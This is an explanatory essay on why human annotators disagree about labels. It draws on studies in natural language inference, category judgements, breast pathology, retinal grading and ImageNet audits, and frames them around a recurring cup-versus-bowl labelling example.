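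The floor is "irreducible" only in a limited sense, because Inoshita defines it relative to a group of annotators, a guideline, the context they see and a category scheme, and changing any of these can move it. In the shop's case, if a side view settled all the photographs that split annotators evenly, the floor would fall from 7% to 2% for a program that also received the side view. A guideline that defined a bowl as wider than it is high might lower it further, and different annotators could raise or lower it. Merging "cup" and "bowl" into "vessel" would reduce it to zero. In GoEmotions, using four categories instead of seven lowered the estimates to between 0.227 and 0.328.

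The floor also concerns only how well a program can predict labels. Ishida and colleagues estimated it for the decisions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores to calculate each paper's chance of acceptance. Their estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. If the conference had accepted every paper above a fixed average score, the scores would have predicted its decisions perfectly and the floor would have been zero, even if the reviewers had given the best papers the lowest scores. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the exercise for more years, therefore claim too much when they describe the floor as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

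## Does asking more people about the same item settle it?

A large enough vote will show which answer is more common, but people may go on disagreeing however many of them the shop asks. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from a language task called *natural language inference*. Annotators read two statements, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decide whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (*entailment*), false given the premise (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). If a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she must be outdoors and can't be in her living room, while the colour of her hair remains open. (Researchers also dispute how strictly to define the task, which more votes can't decide.)

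### Fifty annotators per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether disagreements in this task are only noise around one right answer. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five existing collections and had 50 online workers rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. The researchers dropped workers whose ratings bore little relation to other people's or who gave too few usable ones, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

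If people differ only by noise, the ratings of a pair should form one bell curve centred on the right answer, wider for harder pairs. If people fall into camps, describing the ratings should take two or more curves. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of one or more curves to the rest. They then checked which model gave the 10 unseen ratings a higher probability. Testing on unseen ratings matters because an extra curve can always be made to fit the ratings it was built from, but it should predict new ones better only if the pattern is real.

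For 20% of the pairs, the mixture's second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The mixture rarely needed a third. When the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful. One curve was enough for most pairs, so the "inherent disagreements" of the title, in the sense of separate camps, occur in a sizeable minority of them.

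The 20% can include items on which annotators don't form two camps. Ratings that pile up near one end of the slider have a lopsided distribution, which two bell curves can fit better than one even if it has a single peak. People may also choose different labels when the ratings have a single peak. If the ratings form one broad hump halfway between "neutral" and "entailment", annotators who have to pick a label will split about evenly.

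### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual labels but collected 100 annotations for each item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 items from the SNLI and MNLI collections. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had picked the majority label.

Two of these items show what the extra labels add. The original annotators had voted three to two for entailment over neutral on both. In the first, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis says that the person is falling to safety. The 100 new labels split 50 to 50. In the second, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says that she is listening to music. Here, 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral.

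With only five labels, a real split and a near-consensus had looked the same. If only 7% of annotators favour entailment, it wins a majority of five labels about 3 times in 1,000. This is rare, but Nie and colleagues searched collections of about 10,000 items each for close votes, so they were likely to pick up some flukes. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the chosen SNLI items and 32% of the chosen MNLI items. These items made up about 4% and 5% of the full collections.

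More labels therefore settled some of these items, at least by majority opinion, and confirmed that others divide people. They can also reveal disagreement that didn't show up among five annotators. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), new annotators gave varied labels to 12 items on which the original annotators had been unanimous.

### Showing people more

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences lack context, and found that disagreement grew as context was added. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each to make a hypothesis. Annotators then judged the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings, a measure of their spread, rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

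For example, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group judged the picnicking hypothesis false, while a smaller group still called it neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little context fall back on the same default reading, and that more context gives them more to interpret differently.

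They call this result exploratory, since reading a paragraph takes more effort and tired annotators make more mistakes. But random mistakes should widen a curve without splitting it in two, and the mixture's average advantage over a single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. (This advantage is the gain in the logarithm of the probability of the unseen ratings. It barely changed for paragraphs, at 0.22.)

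The premises in SNLI are captions of photographs. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five annotators judge each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph itself. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 items and rose for 85. It was slightly higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

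The choice of items probably matters, because Riedler and colleagues used only items labelled neutral in SNLI. When a caption leaves out the point in question, people can easily agree on "neutral", and the photograph gives them something to interpret. Results might differ for items whose captions already divide people. Neither study shows that information is useless. A side view would still settle whether the shop's vessel is tall, because Ana and Ben were guessing at its height.

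The annotators also explained their answers, and these explanations changed more than the labels did. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations from the items whose disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, the annotator had kept the same label but given a different reason for it, a change that counting labels doesn't show. Counting labels also doesn't show when different people choose the same label for different reasons, which *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* found in about 13% of its data.

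### Three ways to get a 60 to 40 split

Suppose again that 60 of the shop's 100 annotators label the disputed vessel "bowl" and 40 label it "cup". There may be two stable camps, where 60% of people always say "bowl" and 40% always say "cup". Everyone may instead be undecided and say "bowl" with a probability of 0.6. Or the annotators may be careless and press the "bowl" button 60% of the time without looking, perhaps because it is nearer.

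| | Stable camps | Undecided | Careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a new annotator says "bowl" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that an annotator repeats their answer | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Clear bowls labelled "bowl" | nearly all | nearly all | 60% |

If each person answers once, the shop can't tell the three cases apart, however many people it asks. A new annotator says "bowl" with a probability of 0.6 in all three, so any given count of "bowl" answers has the same probability in each.

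Asking the same people twice can separate stable camps from undecided or careless people, which asking even a million people once each can't do. An undecided person says "bowl" both times with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and "cup" both times with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so they repeat their answer 52% of the time. The same is true of a careless person. If the shop asks ten people twice and they all repeat themselves, it can be fairly sure that they are not undecided or careless, because ten such people would all repeat themselves only about once in 700 tries.

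Real groups are usually mixed, and an intermediate repeat rate is harder to interpret. A rate of 76% could mean that half the people are stable and half undecided, or that everyone has a usual answer and gives it about 86% of the time. In this example, asking a third time would not distinguish the two cases, but asking a fourth time would. People may also repeat an answer only because they remember giving it, so the shop should wait before asking again.

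To separate undecided people from careless ones, the shop needs a different kind of question. It can mix in *control items*, such as vessels that are obviously bowls. An undecided annotator gets these right, but one who isn't looking gets about 40% of them wrong. Nie and colleagues made about one item in ten a hidden control and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the controls fell below 75%. They explained that they couldn't use majority voting or agreement between annotators to screen out careless people, because they wanted to measure disagreement.

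*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators compare pairs of responses on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, and as a control they also saw pairs of identical responses. Their ratings of the repeated pairs changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.445, so much of that disagreement was probably stable.

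The shop can also ask annotators to write down their reasons and review them later. An undecided annotator may have a decent reason for either label and still agree with it a month later, while a careless one will struggle to write a reason or will reject it on review.

### People who contradict themselves

*Consistency is Key* by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reports that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. Sixteen online workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them all again two weeks later. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

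In the inference task, people gave the same label as before 72.6% of the time, and any two people agreed 58.6% of the time. If people had belonged to stable camps, they would have repeated their own labels every time. If everyone had been undecided in the same way, the two figures would have been equal, since asking a person again would be no different from asking someone else. The results fell between these cases, and people contradicted themselves about two thirds as often as they contradicted one another. Some of that may be inattention, which the study could not rule out.

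This result makes people's confidence harder to rely on. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels for an item, and in 83% of responses they chose only one. The paper concludes that much of the variation is between people who each have a clear opinion. Riedler and colleagues found that even when annotators split three to two, their average confidence was about 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. But a person can be sure of one answer today and equally sure of a different one in two weeks, so someone who picks a single label without hesitation may still be "undecided" in the sense of the table.

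Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to classify each text. A text would be subjective if people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they did both. To check this, the researchers had two experts sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The experts' categories did not match the pattern of the two rates, and the experts hardly agreed with each other. On one task, their agreement was close to chance. The study was small, so the method might still work, but repeat rates alone don't seem to classify texts reliably.

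### One true label per item

Statisticians have a standard method for combining labels from people of unequal reliability, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label. Each annotator has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of calling a bowl a cup, and makes these errors independently of the other annotators. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates in advance, so the method estimates both together:

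1. Start with a provisional probability that each vessel is a bowl, such as the share of annotators who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate how common bowls are and how often each annotator mislabels bowls and cups.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each vessel is a bowl, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

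Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, and suppose bowls and cups are equally common. Ana labels a vessel "bowl", and the other two label it "cup". Ana's answer is nine times as likely if the vessel is a bowl as if it is a cup (0.9/0.1), and each of the other answers is two thirds as likely (0.4/0.6). The odds that it is a bowl are therefore 9 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4 to 1, or 80%, although the majority said "cup". This improves on a majority vote if the vessel is in fact one or the other and Ana is better at telling which.

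The same arithmetic fails badly on the disputed vessel. Suppose all 100 annotators have estimated error rates of 10%, because they nearly always agree about clear cases. Sixty say "bowl" and 40 say "cup". The 40 "cup" votes cancel 40 of the "bowl" votes, and each of the remaining 20 multiplies the odds by 9. The final odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to one, in favour of "bowl". This certainty comes entirely from assuming that there is one true label and that every dissenter has made an independent mistake. More annotators with the same split would make the odds even more extreme.

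The model also tends to treat a difference in standards as a difference in reliability. Suppose 60 annotators call a vessel a bowl if it is at least 11 centimetres across, 40 require at least 13, and nobody makes a mistake. For vessels between 11 and 13 centimetres, the model will typically treat the majority's label as correct and estimate that the other 40 annotators often miss bowls. A 2009 extension called GLAD adds a difficulty level for each item, so errors on hard items count less against an annotator, but they still count as errors.

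*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports such a case. Three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A model that assumes each text has one true label would probably count the disagreement as the newcomer's error, because the other two outvote them. The labels alone don't show whether the newcomer misunderstood the guideline or just has a lower threshold for stigma.

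Agreement can depend more on who labels the texts than on the texts themselves. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), small teams looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. The teams had the same task and guideline, but their agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes most of this range to which of its five annotators worked together.

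### Judging one's own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) aimed to separate mistakes from differences that people can defend. Four annotators labelled 500 of the ChaosNLI items. They could choose more than one label but had to write a sentence explaining each choice, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later (about two months, by another account), the same four people read all the pairs, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

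The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own pairs of labels and reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still stood by their reason. Removing these errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. So mistakes explain some of the disagreement in these items, but much of it remained after people had reconsidered.

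In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the premise says cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reason. Under the study's rule, the label is therefore an error, even though two of the other three annotators thought the reason made sense.

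The rule is reasonable, but it measures something slightly different from slips. Each annotator reconsidered after reading everyone else's reasons, so some may have been persuaded by those reasons rather than noticing a mistake. It is also easier to accept a reason than to choose the same label again. An annotator who would now answer "neutral" might still uphold an old argument for "entailment", so the 88.6% doesn't measure how often annotators would repeat their labels.

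Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested which information best identifies the errors. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious by several methods and counted the errors in the top 100. A random ranking would find about 15. Ranking labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them found 35, and ranking them by how rarely the other three annotators had accepted their reasons found 47. Three people who read the reasons were therefore more useful for finding errors than a hundred who only gave labels. The three were also better trained, which may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that the shop would learn more from a few explanations than from another round of votes.

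### Item, annotator and occasion

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from items and how much from people. They treat a label as a measurement. In their model, the chance of an error depends on how difficult the item is for everyone, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and circumstances at the time, such as whether the annotator was tired. The model adds these three effects and converts the sum into a probability.

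Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways. The first was a departure from the consensus, meaning the label whose reasons won the most approval. By this definition, the number of errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). The second was a label whose annotator later rejected the reason for it. By that definition, the number of errors varied widely between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05).

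So some items reliably draw people away from the consensus, but the main predictor of whether people will later reject their own reasons is who they are. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, which they see as challenging the belief that more or better data would resolve it. But there were only four annotators, so one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variation.

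Chew and colleagues found that the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, which for a typical annotator means a probability of about 35% instead of 6%. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label, rather than judging ambiguity from the text. Any accepted label other than the consensus is a departure from it, so the ninefold difference is largely built into the definition. They acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations and describe it as a diagnostic rather than a cause.

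The odds that people rejected their own reasons were also about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this to mean that people find their own readings of ambiguous items coherent. That may be true, but the definition of "ambiguous" also favors this result, because an item counts as ambiguous if an annotator stands by a minority label.

The effect of the occasion is the weakest part of the analysis. Nobody labelled an item twice in these data, so Chew and colleagues scored each label by two rules and treated the scores as two trials. One rule compares the label with the consensus, and the other also depends on whether the author later upheld the reason. The difference between these scores is a poor measure of tiredness or changes of mind. Researchers need to ask the same people about the same items again to measure those, as Abercrombie and colleagues did.

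Features of the text explained very little of the disagreement. Chew and colleagues tried sentence length, shared words and matching names, among others, and found almost no effect. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, looked at words such as "not", "few" and "most", whose effect on what follows from a sentence can be described exactly in logic. In the SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI, these words explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. Choi points out that these items all had close votes to begin with, so logical words might matter more in an ordinary collection.

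There is better evidence that the four annotators had lasting habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which annotator had written a label and its reason. After they reduced the influence of the item's content, the program was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of 50. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction". However, the program may partly be recognising writing style, and a recognisable habit can still be bad.

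### Bookends, whales and oysters

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students to make 540 judgements about category membership in two sessions. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate items, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries, although people would give the same answers if the boundaries were sharp but nobody could locate them.

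Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed their data and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose along a smooth curve as items became more typical of the category. One would expect this if people judge how similar a thing is to a typical member and say "yes" when the similarity passes a threshold. Some items didn't fit the curve, partly because people gave more weight to a thing's appearance when rating how typical it was, and more to its underlying nature when deciding whether it belonged.

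A threshold helps explain how people can have their own standards and still contradict themselves. Suppose annotators call a vessel a "bowl" if it is wider than some cut-off, and their usual cut-offs average 12 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre between people. Each person's cut-off also shifts from day to day, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. People will split evenly over a vessel 12 centimetres across, and about 80% of them will give the same answer when asked again. For a vessel 15 centimetres across, more than 99% will say "bowl", and nearly all will repeat it. Stable camps and undecided people therefore differ only in degree, and a person can belong to a camp for most vessels while being undecided about a few.

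Even stable camps may differ in their criterion or their cut-off. Verheyen and Storms separated these two differences by grouping students who ordered the items alike. Extra groups always allow a closer fit, so the researchers accepted another group only when the fit improved enough to justify it.

One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture. The students seemed to share a criterion for these categories and to differ only in how strictly they applied it. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The two sports groups were almost equal in size. For fish, 79% of the students were in a group that accepted whales more readily than oysters, and the other 21% did the reverse. The groups' orderings were still similar, with correlations of 0.73 for fish and 0.91 for sports.

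Each student answered only once, so the study could not distinguish settled opinions from passing ones. But every student judged all 24 items in a category, so it could distinguish differences in criteria from differences in cut-offs. A shop that buys one label from each of a thousand strangers cannot do this. If it had 40 people judge the same 25 vessels, it would pay for the same number of labels and could check whether the people who reject the disputed vessel are stricter about every vessel or are judging by something else, such as the handle.

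## Do experts and better measurements remove the disagreement?

The annotators in those studies were mostly students and online workers. People who knew more about the subject, or could see more of each item, might disagree less. Medicine is a good place to check, because doctors train for years and a later test sometimes shows who was right.

### Breast biopsies

A pathologist reads a breast biopsy by looking at a slice of tissue under a microscope and deciding how abnormal it is. The main categories are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer-like cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 American pathologists 60 biopsies each from a set of 240 and compared their diagnoses with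 those that a panel of three internationally known experts had agreed on after discussion.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists' readings that matched it | Panel members' own first readings that matched it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All | 75.3% | 90.3% |

Nearly everyone recognised invasive cancer, but fewer than half of the 2,070 readings of atypia biopsies matched the panel's. Most of the mismatches were in neighbouring categories, with 719 readings of "benign", 353 of "DCIS" and 8 of "invasive cancer".

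Expertise helped a little. Pathologists with special training or a reputation in breast pathology matched the panel 79% of the time, and the others 74%. Those who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched it 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The panel members did better, but the comparison is biased in their favor because they wrote the final diagnoses themselves. Before they discussed the biopsies, all three agreed on only 75% of them.

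These figures exaggerate the disagreement in everyday practice. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies, and the pathologists saw one slide per case and could not ask for others. Error rates also depend heavily on which cases a study includes. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, reports that pathologists mistook 0 to 3.2% of benign lesions for DCIS in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, but up to 34% in studies of cases sent for a second opinion.

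Part of the difficulty with atypia comes from the category itself. Elmore and colleagues note that breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and that people impose the diagnostic boundaries. One common form of atypia can consist of the same kind of cells as low-grade DCIS. Some pathologists call it atypia if the cells occupy fewer than two ducts or measure less than 2 millimetres in total, and DCIS otherwise. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* describes this distinction as purely quantitative rather than biological. With a better microscope, a pathologist can establish that a patch measures 1.9 millimetres, but not that 2 millimetres is the right cutoff. Doctors can't report only the size because treatment depends on the category, as an editorial quoted by CLP Magazine points out.

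### More tissue and the patient's later course

Other doubtful biopsies are relative borderline cases, which a better method can settle. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Pathological underestimation and biomarkers concordance rates in breast cancer patients*, reviewed 735 patients whose needle biopsies had shown only DCIS. Surgery showed that the biopsy had underestimated the disease in 392 of them (53.3%). A needle removes only a small sample, so more opinions on that sample would not have found a tumour that the needle missed.

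Chemical stains can also help. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists used both the cells' appearance and a stain for the protein E-cadherin, and correctly identified 86.9% of lobular carcinomas, which can resemble ductal ones. It also cites a study in which pathologists correctly identified two neighbouring lobular diagnoses only 17% and 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers merged the two. Unlike the stain, the merger adds no information about the tissue, and accuracy rises because pathologists no longer have to tell the two diagnoses apart.

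In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) tested how far discussion among experts can resolve disagreement. They chose ten biopsies on which local pathologists had disagreed, and asked 13 breast specialists from Britain and Ireland whether each showed atypia. The answer affects follow-up care in Britain, where a woman with this kind of atypia has a further procedure and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years, while a woman without it returns to routine screening.

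After the specialists met twice to discuss the cases, overall agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2%, and the number of unanimous verdicts rose from two to four. The vote on one case went from 9–4 in favour of atypia to 11–0, while the vote on another went from 7–6 to 5–4. Fewer specialists voted the second time, which may account for some of the change. In the cases that stayed divided, the specialists sometimes agreed on what they saw but not on what it meant. Some took a loss of the cells' regular orientation as evidence of atypia, and others as evidence against it.

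The patients' later health could not show who was right, because El Sheikh and colleagues had chosen only biopsies with benign follow-up. Even in a more varied group, follow-up would give limited help with a single patient, because atypia only raises the risk of cancer. A woman who has it may stay healthy, and a woman who doesn't may develop cancer. Records of thousands of women could show which definition of atypia predicts cancer best, which would be a good reason to prefer that definition, but someone would still have to decide how much extra risk justifies another procedure. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

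Different national guidelines don't seem to explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from three countries graded DCIS in 425 women as low, intermediate or high. Their agreement was 0.50 on a kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Allowing for the guidelines they used raised it only to 0.53.

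### Dust and haemorrhages

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, from photographs on a scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called *adjudication*.

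Before discussion, the specialists' majority grade identified 88.1% of the cases that they finally agreed were moderate or worse. They identified the other 25 photographs (11.9%) only in discussion, and the majority had first graded 22 of these as having no retinopathy. This suggests that the specialists had overlooked signs of disease, since a dispute about where "moderate" begins would more often have produced a first grade of "mild".

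Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority grade of three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in the retina. A specialist gave a reason for each of the 193 differences. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 39, the grades differed over whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A closer look can settle both kinds of case. Another 30 depended on whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can decide whether the grade is mild or moderate.

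Some disagreements were about the grades themselves. For instance, the official definitions did not make clear whether certain photographs with many haemorrhages were moderate or severe. The specialists resolved many of these cases by agreeing on more precise definitions, which made their grades more consistent but gave them no new information about the eyes. The same project used fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a sign of swelling. In the photographs used to adjust the model, a deposit counted if it was within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). In the test photographs, the limit was one disc diameter. A deposit one and a half diameters away therefore counted only in the first set, although anyone could have measured the distance.

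In *MAPLES-DR* (2024), retinal specialists regraded 198 photographs from an older collection, and both better viewing and a different definition changed the grades. With tools that made small lesions easier to see, the specialists found enough microaneurysms to regrade half of the supposedly healthy retinas as mild. They also required at least four haemorrhages for the next grade up, whereas the older collection had required only one haemorrhage or five microaneurysms. So two doctors who both count two haemorrhages can correctly give different grades if they use different definitions.

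Adjudication doesn't always end in agreement either. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a senior specialist chose the grade if two specialists still disagreed after each had graded a photograph three times. The dataset has one label for that photograph, like any other, so models are trained or tested on it as if the experts had agreed.

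### When the biopsy is also in doubt

Dermatologists can often take a biopsy when a photograph of the skin leaves them unsure. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for photographs that really are hard to diagnose. They trained five designs of image classifier on a large public collection of magnified skin photographs and picked out 190 images that every design got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed these images and 80 others that every design had got right.

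The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnoses was 0.61 on the easier images but 0.08 on the difficult ones, which is barely better than chance. Wrong records could explain this drop even if the images weren't ambiguous, because good classifiers and good dermatologists would both disagree with a wrong diagnosis, and Cino and colleagues' method would select such images. But wrong records would not make the dermatologists disagree with one another, and their mutual agreement also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275. Photography was part of the problem, since 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose easily.

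A biopsy would settle many of these cases, but not all. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, in which pathologists who examined the tissue reached a kappa of only about 0.5, so they disagreed about as much as the people whose disagreement a biopsy is supposed to settle.

Sometimes every expert on a panel gives a different diagnosis. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, sorted skin cases by whether three dermatologists all agreed, two agreed, or each gave a different answer. In the larger of two collections, other dermatologists' three best guesses included the reference diagnosis in 92% of the unanimous cases and 62% of the cases with complete disagreement. An AI system's score fell from 82% to 63%. It is unclear what a "wrong" answer means when the experts who set the standard disagreed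 completely.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) concludes that the labels in medical imaging are "a contingent social artifact", and that 94% accuracy on them does not mean a model matches clinical reality 94% of the time. The warning about accuracy is right, but "contingent social artifact" describes some labels much better than others. People chose the 2-millimetre limit for atypia, whereas whether a mark on a photograph was dust did not depend on anyone's choice.

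### Looking again at ImageNet

Everyday photographs have no equivalent of a biopsy, so people who audit image collections mostly look at the pictures again. Researchers audited ImageNet this way several times around 2020 and 2021. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) summarises the main findings: about 6% of the validation images had wrong labels, many images showed several objects, and some distinctions between classes seemed arbitrary.

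Checking carefully fixes some of these problems but not others. Giunchiglia and colleagues found a guitar-shaped birthday cake that ImageNet labels "acoustic guitar", an error anyone can correct. They also found two similar pictures of a shore, one labelled "seashore" and the other "lakeside". Knowing where the photographer stood would settle which label is right for each. But a car can be both a sports car and a convertible, and knowing more about cars won't show which single label it should have.

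Meding and colleagues found evidence that unclear categories don't cause most of the mistakes that models make. They ran 11 very different models on the 50,000 validation images. Allowing for one exception per image, they found that the models all got 46.0% of the images right and 11.5% wrong. The remaining 42.5% were of intermediate difficulty, so any differences between the models had to come from those images.

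If ambiguity made images hard, ambiguous images should be more common in this middle group. Meding and colleagues tested this with data from an earlier audit, in which five people examined each of 5,440 images that a program had flagged as possibly mislabelled. They counted an image as ambiguous if the five did not all agree. About 9% of the middle group was ambiguous, almost the same as the 8.8% for the whole collection.

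The 9% estimate of ambiguity is probably too low, because nobody examined the images that the program did not flag. In a separate experiment, four people classified 607 of the intermediate images and disagreed about 15% of them, which still leaves most of the group undisputed. The 9% could also include some clear images, because one careless person in five was enough to make an image count as ambiguous. The comparison also gives no separate figure for the images that every model got wrong.

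Another experiment gives a better idea of what makes images hard. Eight people answered questions about 300 images. The models were right 64% of the time when people saw a clear main category and 37% when they saw none. They were right 61% of the time when an object appeared in a normal way and 34% when its position or angle was very odd. An odd angle can defeat a model without making anyone doubt what the object is, and better models or more varied training photographs should help with that. (These models averaged only 69% accuracy, so current ones would find fewer images hard.)

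### Is a picture of a bird a bird?

The 2021 CATS4ML contest collected images likely to confuse image classifiers. Ten participants searched a public collection for images that a machine might have labelled wrongly with one of 23 words, such as "bird", "canoe" or "coach", and found 10,668 distinct image-word pairs (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023, *Is a picture of a bird a bird*). Professional raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged whether each word fitted its image.

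The researchers counted a pair as a clear yes if at least two thirds of its ratings were yes, and as a clear no if at least two thirds were no. By this rule, 40.3% of pairs were a clear yes, 21.2% were a clear no and 38.5% were ambiguous. These shares don't describe images in general, because the participants were looking for difficult cases. The differences between words are more informative. Only 3 of 55 pairs for "graduation" were ambiguous, compared with 187 of 215 for "coach" and, more surprisingly, 1,433 of 2,781 for "bird".

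More information would settle many of the ambiguous pairs. Nobody can tell from a photograph of a festive meal whether it was a Thanksgiving dinner, or from a white coat whether its wearer is a physician, but the people in the photographs know. Expertise is less useful for deciding where a category ends. An ornithologist has no special authority on whether a drawing of a bird should get the label "bird", because that depends on whether the label is for a wildlife survey or a picture search.

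The wording of the task also mattered. A second group of raters saw 8,326 of the pairs along with a machine's answer, and had to say whether the machine was right. This is logically the same question, but 35.8% of the pairs moved to a different category. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. About half of the ambiguous pairs became clear, and about a quarter of the clear ones became ambiguous. For one picture of a flycatcher, 63% of the first ratings were "unsure", while 93% of the second group said it was a bird, even though the machine's answer was no. A pair can therefore look ambiguous under one wording and clear under another, without any change in what people know about the picture or see in it.

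### Where does agreement level off?

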